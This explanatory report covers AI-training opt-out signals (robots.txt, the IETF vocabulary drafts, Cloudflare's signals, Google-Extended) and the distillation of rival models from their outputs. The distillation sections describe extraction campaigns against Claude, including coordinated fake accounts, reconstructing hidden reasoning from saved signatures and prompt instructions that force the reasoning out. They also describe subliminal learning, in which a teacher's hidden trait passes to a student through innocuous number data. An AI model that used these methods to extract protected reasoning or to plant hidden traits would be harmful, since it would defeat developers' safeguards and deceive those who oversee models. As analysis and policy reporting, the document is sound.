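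### What robots.txt does, and who must obey it

Most of these signals sit in robots.txt, which consists of groups. Each group names a crawler and then lists the paths it may or may not fetch. A newspaper that wanted to keep OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, away from everything except its press releases would write:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

Both rules match a page in the press folder, so the longer one applies. These rules control only whether the crawler fetches a page. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google made the same point in an October 2026 video, saying that robots.txt covers crawling and not what happens to the content afterwards.

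If a company runs one crawler for training and another for search, a publisher can approximate a rule about use by blocking one and allowing the other. This fails when one crawler serves both purposes, or when the publisher has never heard of the crawler. It also doesn't cover copies on other sites, such as a wire story that a hundred newspapers have published.

In the United States, robots.txt is legally little more than a request. In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed a claim by Ziff Davis that OpenAI had bypassed an access control by ignoring the file. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. It can still matter as evidence. OpenAI, for example, has argued that publishers who didn't block its crawler had licensed the copying.

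European law gives opt-out signals more force. The exception for text and data mining in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive does not apply to a work whose owner has expressly reserved the right to mine it. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. A developer that mines a page despite a valid reservation needs a licence or another exception, such as the one for scientific research, which applies even if the owner objects. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

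A voluntary code of practice under the Act adds a commitment to follow robots.txt. Most of the largest American and European model companies have signed it, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). The commitment covers only the training of general-purpose models (Open Future, *IEFT AI preferences working group*, 2025). A training opt-out can therefore have legal consequences in Europe that the code doesn't give to a retrieval opt-out.

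### The quarrel over AI use

The working group, AIPREF, initially had a deadline of 31 August 2025, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Paul Keller of Open Future and Martin Thomson of Mozilla edit its vocabulary, so Open Future's accounts of the meetings come from a participant. A separate draft specifies how to attach the vocabulary's terms to a page, for instance on a "Content-Usage" line in robots.txt.

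Version 03 of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), posted on 5 September 2025, set out four categories. The widest was Automated Processing, defined almost word for word as the directive defines text and data mining. It contained AI Training and Search, and AI Training contained Generative AI Training. A preference about a wide category applied to the narrower ones unless the publisher specified otherwise, so a newspaper could write "bots=n, search=y" to refuse everything except search listings.

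An earlier version also included AI Use, meaning the use of a page as input to a trained model. On 8 August the group's chairs told the editors to remove it because they saw no way to reach agreement.

Publishers had wanted that category most. According to Open Future, many of them thought the damage from training was already done, but that they still had some leverage over chatbots that needed current articles. At a later meeting, some participants cited data showing that crawling for retrieval was replacing traffic from search. They also complained of invented or misattributed answers, including what they called "Frankenstein recipes".

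Opponents thought AI Use would cover far too much. Readers use AI to translate pages, reformat them or read them aloud, and a site could have objected to all of these uses. Supporters answered that a preference is only a request, and the draft listed accessibility, research and education among the reasons for ignoring one. The opponents feared that legislators would later make the requests binding and cited the European code as a precedent. Open Future considered this fear overstated because the code's robots.txt commitment covers only training. It also observed that leaving AI Use out largely matched what AI developers wanted.

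The objection to the 2025 wording is a good one. A screen reader that describes a photograph for a blind reader and an answer engine that rewrites the news for millions may both feed the page to a trained model, so a category based on that step covers both. But without the category, a publisher who objected only to the answer engine had to refuse all automated processing and then allow search, which would also have refused uses the publisher did not object to. Open Future expected many publishers to do this.

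The chairs asked the group for final approval of the drafts that September. In IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), they wrote that they had not anticipated the response. The group did not approve the drafts, and the deadline moved to August 2026.

### Zürich and the training inside search

The group met in Zürich from 30 September to 2 October 2025. Participants from AI developers that also run search engines argued for categories based on what the user sees. According to Open Future, a small team first tried a compromise that kept the training categories and added AI Output, a category for anything an AI-based system shows its users. Within AI Output, Search covered results that link to the source and show only verbatim excerpts.

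The compromise had a flaw. If a newspaper refused training but allowed search, a search engine that trains its ranking software on the pages in its index could not list the newspaper without ignoring the refusal. A representative of one search company confirmed that ordinary search, as it works today, depends heavily on such training. Only weeks earlier, Open Future had thought it possible to separate using pages in a working search system from training the system on them.

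The team's second proposal therefore put the training needed to produce each kind of output in the same category as the output. A third category, foundational model training, was to cover training for general purposes, though nobody settled its scope. The participants could not agree to call the search category "search" because people meant different things by the word, so they used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder.

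Search engines use trained models to rank pages, so a rule that allows search output must also allow the training behind it. That leaves open how much training search needs. A company could claim that a very large general model helps it rank pages. The proposal would then depend on a limit on what else the company may do with that model, and a publisher could not easily check whether the company complied.

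### The meetings of 2026

By March 2026 the group had removed many of the disputed terms from the draft, and AI Output had drawn criticism. The IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026) records a discussion of when model production ends. One participant suggested asking whether the model's weights are changing. He also said that all search now uses AI and only the output differs. When asked whether companies might change their technology to get around the definitions, he predicted that search engines would leave a page out of the index rather than maintain an older system for it. If he was right, publishers that opted out of AI in search would in practice be excluded from search altogether.

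According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), participants at the April meeting in Toronto agreed to drop "weights" and "parameters" from the definition of training, to avoid loopholes and keep it from going out of date. They simplified the definition to using an asset "in the production or refinement of an AI model". One proposal was to add a note that this included fine-tuning and LoRA adapters.

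They also preferred a definition covering AI models in general to one limited to generative models. Some feared a bait-and-switch, in which a company trains a model for another purpose and later uses it to generate text. They agreed that if a system retrieves a site's content and then trains a model on it, the site's training preference also applies.

Neither decision about the training definition lasted. Version 07, which Keller and Thomson posted on 19 August, defined training as modifying "the learned parameters" of a model that generates synthetic content. That version had only two categories, training and search. After another meeting at the end of August, version 08, posted on 14 September, restored the AI Use category.

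### The three definitions in version 08

Keller and Thomson (2026) now define these categories for any "asset", meaning a digital file or stream of data:

| Category and label | Definition | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training (train-ai) | "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model" | Leaves out training a model for exclusively non-generative tasks, even if it could generate |
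| AI Use (ai-use) | "Using an asset as input to a generative AI model", if the asset "is not directly provided by the user" | Leaves out anything that counts as AI Training |
| Search (search) | "Using an asset in an application" whose "primary purpose" is to "select assets and direct users to the location of those assets" | Results must link to the source; excerpts must help users judge relevance; summaries don't count |

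A generative AI model is one that someone uses or makes available to generate synthetic content. A model for classifying, ranking or scoring is not generative under this definition, even if it writes out reasons for its scores.

The draft opens with a notice that none of its contents reflect consensus in the working group. It allows a third value, "unknown", besides "allowed" and "disallowed", but does not specify how software should treat it. Under Article 4 in European law, however, a work without a reservation is open to mining.

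None of the three labels is now as broad as the European right over text and data mining. In version 03, "bots=n" covered nearly as much as a text-and-data-mining reservation. A publisher that wants to reserve the whole right, including the training of non-generative models, would now need different wording.

According to Cooper, who runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, by November the group was close to settling the definition of training and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search, but AI use remained contentious. The IETF mailing list shows an online meeting on 21 October, a draft agenda for a November session in San Francisco and a poll about meeting again in February 2027. No version 09 had appeared on the list by 6 November.

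### Observable outcomes and learned parameters

According to the draft, its categories describe "concrete, observable outcomes" and are meant to avoid the internal details of systems. A change to a model's learned parameters is an internal detail that hardly anyone outside the company can observe. The definition of Search fits this approach much better, since anyone can check whether a results page links to the source.

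The parameter test has the advantage of covering fine-tuning by any company at any time, without anyone having to decide when a model is finished. But the definition also requires the model to be generative, which depends on how somebody uses it. If a company trains a model to rank pages and later makes it available for writing text, the model becomes generative under the draft's definition. The draft doesn't specify whether the earlier training then becomes AI Training, so the bait-and-switch that worried people in Toronto is still possible.

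The second difficulty is that Search overrides the other two categories. Suppose the regional newspaper with the bridge story writes:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

A search engine may train a ranking model on the story. It may also train a generative model on it, for example to choose which sentence to show under the link, as long as the model and its outputs are used only for the permitted kind of search. It may not put an AI summary of the story above the links, because summaries fall outside Search and count as AI Use. It also may not train a general chatbot on the story.

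The override lets newspapers refuse AI training without dropping out of search results. But "train-ai=n" then no longer rules out all training, and publishers have to trust the search company to keep its search models separate from its general ones. In Toronto, one participant had already warned that companies might train general models under the guise of search.

A newspaper that writes only "train-ai=n" also leaves a gap, because its preference about search is unknown. If Search overrides AI Training, the newspaper has apparently not refused the training of a generative model for search.

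### Hard cases

The wording settles some of the techniques that fall between training and retrieval and leaves others open:

| Case | Result under version 08 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A stored index of embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find passages by meaning | Not AI Training; Search if it leads users to links; AI Use once a passage goes into a chatbot | Whether building the index counts as anything before someone uses it |
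| A saved cache of a page the model has read | AI Use, if the system fetched the page | Whether later questions answered from the cache count again |
| A trained cache, learned from the page but stored outside the model | AI Use, and possibly AI Training | Whether the learned numbers belong to the model |
| A small adapter generated from the page | AI Training if the operator merges it into the weights | Whether a detachable adapter modifies the model's parameters |
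| A model that ranks pages | Not AI Training; Search if it ranks links for users | Nothing for search, but ranking job applicants or advertisements is in no category |
| A page whose address the user pastes into a chat | Undecided | Whether a link "directly" provides the page |

Under the Toronto wording, generating an adapter would almost certainly have counted as training, because it refines a model. Under version 08, an operator can argue that the adapter is separate from the learned parameters and leaves them unchanged. The trained cache raises the same question. A site that refuses both training and use is probably covered either way. The question matters more for a site that refuses training but allows AI use in return for links, because an operator could let a page affect the model's output for months and still call it use.

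By contrast, test-time training counts as training under the definition, even when its effect is gone within seconds. A system that fetches the bridge story, adjusts its weights for one answer and then restores them has modified learned parameters, so a site that allows AI use but refuses training has refused this too. The definition also leaves open whether training on a rewritten version of a page still uses the original asset.

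The most important case in practice is probably a user pasting a link. If a reader copies the article's text into a chatbot, the reader has provided it directly, and AI Use doesn't apply. But if the reader pastes only the address, the system has to visit the newspaper's site itself. One participant in Toronto feared that this would let people bypass a site's controls. In August, participants on the mailing list discussed three scenarios for what "directly provided" should mean, and the question is still on the list of open issues.

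When a reader asks software for help with a page that is already open, there is a strong case that the reader provided the page. The case is weaker when the reader asks for today's local news and the software chooses the page. Pasting a link falls between the two. The publisher's loss may depend less on who supplied the link than on whether the reader would otherwise have opened the page. The draft could treat a link as directly provided only when the user names a particular page. That would protect translation and accessibility tools and keep most answer engines within AI Use, but publishers would still lose some visits from readers who paste links to get summaries.

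### Cloudflare's signals and the shared token

Companies have introduced their own signals without waiting for the IETF. Cloudflare's Content Signals, published in September 2025, also have three categories: "search", which excludes AI-generated summaries; "ai-input", for retrieval and grounding; and "ai-train", for training and fine-tuning. For the millions of sites whose robots.txt files it manages, Cloudflare set "search" to yes and "ai-train" to no, and left "ai-input" unset.

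Cloudflare's short definitions are easier to apply than the IETF's, partly because they leave out the hard cases. They have no exception for links that users supply, and they do not clearly allow the training that search needs. Read literally, the default on those sites therefore gives search engines the same contradictory instruction that troubled participants at the Zürich meeting. Unlike the IETF, Cloudflare can enforce a refusal, because its network can block a crawler.

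On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler device, a single robots.txt token for refusing AI training. The site puts the token where the name of a crawler would normally go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Existing software can read this format, and the site no longer needs a separate group for each company's crawler. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will honour the token from 1 February 2027 and that Google plans to start early that year. OpenAI gave its timing as the coming months, and Anthropic had begun the work but gave no date. The proposal, by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper thinks it could still become the standard in practice, since the four companies include the largest providers of both search and AI.

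The companies describe the token's scope differently, so the same line in the same file would refuse only training at one company and both training and retrieval at another. The proposal relies on the working group's definition of AI training. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* refers to "foundational generative AI training", which might leave out some later fine-tuning. Google plans to treat the token as a refusal under its existing control, Google-Extended, which also covers grounding. According to *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026), a publisher that refuses training may therefore also disappear from Gemini's grounded answers unless it sets Google-Extended separately.

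Cooper mainly criticizes the token for having no counterpart for search, even though Google and Microsoft account for almost the entire web search market. The two companies could have used the working group's definition to let sites accept search and refuse training in one place. She also notes that the industry has shifted its attention from training to inference, which the token doesn't cover.

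### One Google crawl for search and AI answers

Google-Extended itself divides activities by product. As Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, describes it, a site can use it to refuse the training of Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. It does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the generated answers in Google Search:

| Control | General model training | Retrieval for chatbots | AI answers in search results | Ordinary links |
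|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF version 08 | train-ai | ai-use | ai-use | search |
| Cloudflare | ai-train | ai-input | ai-input | search |
| Shared token | Yes | No, except at Google by default | No | No |
| Google-Extended | Yes, for Gemini | Yes, for the Gemini apps and Vertex AI | No | No |

Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, for ordinary search results and AI Overviews, so a newspaper that blocks it loses its place in Google Search. The newspaper can instead tell Google to show no snippet. This keeps its text out of the generated answers, but also removes the preview text that might persuade someone to click its ordinary link. In May 2025 a Google DeepMind vice-president testified in the US search monopoly case that Google's search division could train its AI products on pages whose owners had opted out of AI training through Google-Extended.

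Competition authorities have taken up the problem because most publishers depend too heavily on Google to leave it. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the authority to impose rules on the company's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and similar features without leaving ordinary search. Google responded that it was exploring such a control. Cloudflare argued that the proposal did not go far enough and that Google should have to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that publishers could block the AI crawler themselves instead of relying on Google to honour a setting.

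Separate crawlers would make a refusal easier to enforce and check, but someone would still have to define search to settle which crawler may collect pages for an AI model that ranks links. That definition would run into the same problem as in Zürich. A control within Google could match the product more closely, but outsiders would find it harder to verify.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into whether Google abused a dominant position by using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate compensation, and without letting publishers refuse unless they gave up access to Google Search. The investigation also covers the use of YouTube videos to train Google's models. Opening the case did not establish that Google had broken the law.

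Both authorities are concerned mainly with the condition Google sets for appearing in its search results, and much less with whether a page changes a model's weights. A newspaper could use version 08's labels to express the refusal they have in mind, by writing "ai-use=n, search=y". The IETF cannot make Google obey those labels, but a competition authority can order it to offer an equivalent choice. Such an order would bind only Google, so publishers would still depend on other companies choosing to honour a refusal of retrieval.

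## Training one model on another model's answers

A web publisher can post an opt-out signal before any crawler arrives. An AI model produces answers only when someone asks for them, and the company selling them can set conditions in a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from training competing models on the answers they buy. In 2026, breaches of those conditions became a subject of dispute between the US and Chinese governments.

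### Learning from probabilities and from text

Distillation trains a student model to make the same predictions as a teacher. In its fullest form, the developer runs both models on the same text and compares their probabilities for each next token. At one position in the text, the usual loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is:

loss = sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

Here P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, and Q(v) is the student's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The software sums it over every position and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total.

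Suppose the text so far is "The council closed the", and only three words can follow. The student computes a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.13, and gradient descent pushes each score by an amount proportional to P(v) − Q(v):

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push on the student's score, from the probabilities | Push if the student's developer sees only the word "bridge" |
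|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| road | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| school | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The last column shows the update when the developer has only the teacher's written answer. The loss is the ordinary one from pre-training, −log Q(bridge), and the update lowers "road" even though both models give it the same probability. Over thousands of answers, the teacher will write "road" about a fifth of the time, and the pushes will again average out to +0.2, 0 and −0.2. Written answers give the student the same training signal with more noise, so a developer can partly make up for missing probabilities by collecting more text.

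Training on a teacher model's probabilities requires much more access than training on its written answers. A large model may have more than 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a developer normally needs the teacher's weights to get a probability for each one. It also helps if both models split text into the same tokens. A company making a smaller version of its own model has all of this, while a competitor can usually get only written answers, by opening an account.

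### Inference for the seller, data for the buyer

To distil from text, a developer sends a teacher model a large set of questions, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes a student model on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about this practice. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. One customer could probably collect that many answers without attracting attention.

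The seller answers each of these queries by running inference, which leaves the teacher's weights unchanged and earns the company its usual fee. The buyer collects the answers as data and later trains a model on them using other computers. A query may not show that its answer will be used for training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

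Spreading queries across many accounts makes them harder to notice. Lawfare reports that Anthropic, in a letter to American lawmakers, attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used more than 25,000 accounts. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might produce. Some days were much heavier. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

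A single query can be a customer's use of a chatbot, a sale of inference by the model's developer, and a source of training data for another company. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

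A teacher model can also contribute without writing any of the student's training text. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide to provide scores for reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's own model. Alibaba used Claude to help build the software it uses to develop models. A rule against training on outputs covers the grades only if a score counts as training material, and it probably doesn't cover the software. A ban on using outputs to develop a competing model would cover both, but it would also apply to a programmer at a rival company who asks Claude to fix a bug.

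### What the seller can enforce

Distillation is not illegal in itself. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. Both restrictions depend on what the new model is for. A law firm that fine-tunes a small model on Claude's answers to sort its own files uses the same technique as a rival laboratory, but seems to fall outside the restriction because it isn't competing with Anthropic.

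A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. Intermediaries had logged these conversations between their own users and Claude. They may have broken Anthropic's terms by doing so, but SenseTime could answer that it never accepted those terms for these conversations. Anthropic might still argue that SenseTime encouraged the breach, but that is harder to prove than a breach by Anthropic's own customer.

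Copyright would bind such buyers even if they have signed nothing, but it probably doesn't protect most model outputs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by a machine, the federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright law requires a human author. If Claude writes the whole answer to a user's short question, there may be no author and therefore no copyright. If the answer includes the user's own writing, the user is the author of that part, not Anthropic. A laboratory that did own its outputs would still face the fair use defence that laboratories themselves rely on when they train on books and newspapers.

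The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers sold to millions of customers are hardly secret, and the Act expressly allows reverse engineering. The raw reasoning a model produces before it answers is a stronger candidate for protection, because Anthropic hides it from customers. The Act also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so a copier's use of a false identity would help the laboratory's case.

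The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using information for a forbidden purpose does not by itself exceed authorised access. A paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers has therefore probably only broken a contract, whereas someone who reaches Claude with a stolen key has no authorisation at all. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that neither Act is likely to be enough against coordinated, state-backed extraction.

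These claims are mostly about how a company gained access to a model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that uses a false address has broken a rule before it trains anything. If the laboratory had an honest account in a permitted country, Anthropic could rely only on its contract.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported attempts to extract their models' abilities, according to Lawfare. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini. Anthropic gave the largest figures, more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and published much larger ones in September:

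| Company | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, without a count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

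The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. Not every exchange is a training example, either. Most of Zhipu's exchanges were requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Much of the effort went into getting Claude's reasoning. A student model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer, so Anthropic returns a coded reference, or signature, in place of the raw reasoning. Software can later send the signature back to let Claude continue where it stopped. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Alibaba used a simpler method, adding an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer.

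Anthropic has since begun to summarise Claude's reasoning and to stop new accounts from editing the conversation that precedes it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. Even a 90% cut would have left Alibaba with about 15 million exchanges from its summer campaign, far more than the Shanghai researchers needed. The defences should matter more for the hidden reasoning than for ordinary answers, which a company can't withhold from distillers without also withholding them from customers.

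On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to its covert use to extract restricted capabilities.

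Five of the six names also appear in Anthropic's September account, which gives those accusations some support, although the agencies may have drawn on the company's evidence. Some of the details are doubtful. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 that January, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download and adapt. These problems don't undermine the evidence of fake accounts, but they make the advisory weak evidence of which models were trained on which others' answers.

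The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the harvested data is less useful. This could work without proof of who is asking. But honest customers who were wrongly suspected would pay for worse answers and might never find out.

### How much distillation explains

The Chinese government doesn't deny that its companies distil. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne. They were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but they contain no instruction to use American models.

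The two sides disagree more sharply about how much distillation matters. In the same article, a US official says Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy. In November a joint report by two House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the data. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

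The counts can't settle this because they measure how much the companies took, not how much their models improved. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to about 150 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the 3.3 trillion in the opening section's example of pre-training. A company could not build a general model from that alone, but it could use it in the later stages of training, where a much smaller amount of good material can change how well a model writes code or works through a problem. "Core" and "one factor" may both be fair descriptions if one side means those later stages and the other means the whole model.

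Better evidence would come from training the same student model twice, once with the harvested answers and once without. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This makes a substantial effect plausible, but it doesn't show what Alibaba or DeepSeek could have achieved without Claude, since they have other data and can also learn from one another's published models.

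American export controls on chips are based on the assumption that a developer with fewer chips falls behind. Distillation weakens that assumption, because a Chinese developer can use an answer many times after it took a lot of computation to produce on American hardware. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it. The two views are compatible, since distillation can reduce the number of chips a developer needs without reducing it to zero.

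### What Washington has done

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April, is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed-source, American-owned models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require assessments of extraction attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April.

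The White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, the next day. According to ASIS International, it commits the government to sharing information about foreign campaigns with AI companies and helping those companies coordinate. In July, a senior official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

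Later bills have focused on defence. A July bill would let developers and researchers share more information about security threats, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. An October bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepare federal guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The government can also put foreign organisations on the Entity List, so that American companies need a licence to export to them. Zhipu was already on the list, but by mid-October the government had not added any organisation over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

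None of these measures gives a laboratory ownership of its model's answers. They target foreign companies and covert extraction, and leave distillation between two American companies to be governed by contract. This avoids restricting a technique that nearly every developer uses, but whether the rules apply then depends more on the nationality of the company training the student model than on anything about the training.

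### Companies that train on other people's work

The laboratories' objection to others training on their models' answers sounds odd beside their defence in the copyright cases, because they trained those models on books and articles, mostly without asking. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's February accusation with what was already standard practice in the industry, and Johnson's July article described the ownership of data in AI systems as "fraught". *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that the borrowing also goes both ways, because prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models.

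That last comparison is weak because a company that publishes a model's weights under an open licence has invited others to build on them, while Anthropic has refused permission. The comparison with authors is much closer. A Chinese laboratory could argue that it took only patterns and facts from Claude's answers, as OpenAI argues about newspaper articles, and its case would be stronger than OpenAI's because the answers probably have no copyright.

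A reply can be pieced together from Anthropic's published accounts. The company accepts distillation as a normal method and notes that laboratories routinely distil their own models. It reserves the word "illicit" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale, usually carried out with fake accounts and stolen cards and keys. On this view, operating 25,000 false accounts differs from crawling public web pages because it involves deception.

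The distinction is real, but the laboratories fall on both sides of it. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books also concerned how the company had obtained the text. And if a company may sell a model's answers on the condition that buyers don't train on them, a newspaper should be able to set the same condition on the articles it sells to subscribers. A laboratory can hold both positions consistently only if it accepts such conditions when they bind its own crawlers.

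The laboratories fear that a student model will take their customers even if it never repeats a sentence of Claude's. In court, they dispute the equivalent harm to authors, which Judge Chhabria called market dilution. On 1 September, the Department of Justice asked Judge Stein to reject that idea. A week later, three security agencies, including the Department's own FBI, condemned Chinese companies for using American models' answers to make cheaper substitutes. The government's two positions can be legally consistent, since the first concerns copyright and the second mainly concerns fraud and breach of contract, and both favour American developers.

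The laboratories can object to distillation on safety grounds, an argument that authors don't have. Anthropic contends that a distilled model acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and that it can become more useful for dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the exchanges collected from the teacher barely mention those subjects. Its main example is Zhipu. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations, and anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. This is a strong reason to test such models before release. But a model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous if Zhipu had trained it without Claude, so the danger supports a rule about what a model can do, regardless of its training data.

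### A fondness for wolves, passed on in numbers

The text that passes from teacher to student can carry more than its apparent content. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model could acquire a teacher's trait from data that had nothing to do with it, an effect known as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe that work as finding the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They then studied it in open models, mainly the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, with this procedure:

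1. They gave the teacher a hidden instruction to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a student on the numbers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They put 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" to the student, 100 times each, and counted the answers that named the animal.

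The student was the same model as the teacher, minus the instruction. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. Afterwards the result depended heavily on the system prompt, a short text at the start of the context that tells the model what it is. These are the rates with an adapter of rank 32, where the rank measures how complex a change the adapter can make:

| System prompt during fine-tuning | System prompt during the test | Answers mentioning wolves |
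|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 95.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.7% |

The trait was stored in the student's changed weights, but the student needed the right context to show it, so a tester who left out the system prompt could easily have missed it. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's name. The effect mostly disappeared when they switched the adapter off only while the model processed the word "Qwen".

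The effect was also fragile. With the matching Qwen prompt, the wolf rate fell to 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. The student did not pick up a liking for dolphins at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning. When the researchers updated all the student's weights instead of training an adapter, the effect disappeared. They conclude that it is an artefact of adapter training and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether this explains the results with GPT models.

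When the trait does pass on, a few tokens seem to carry most of it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures how much more probable each token in the teacher's output is under the trait instruction than under a neutral one. On average, the five most affected tokens in each sequence accounted for 71% of the total difference in data from a teacher told to give malicious responses, and 67% in data from a teacher that liked owls. A person reading the data would be unlikely to spot these tokens.

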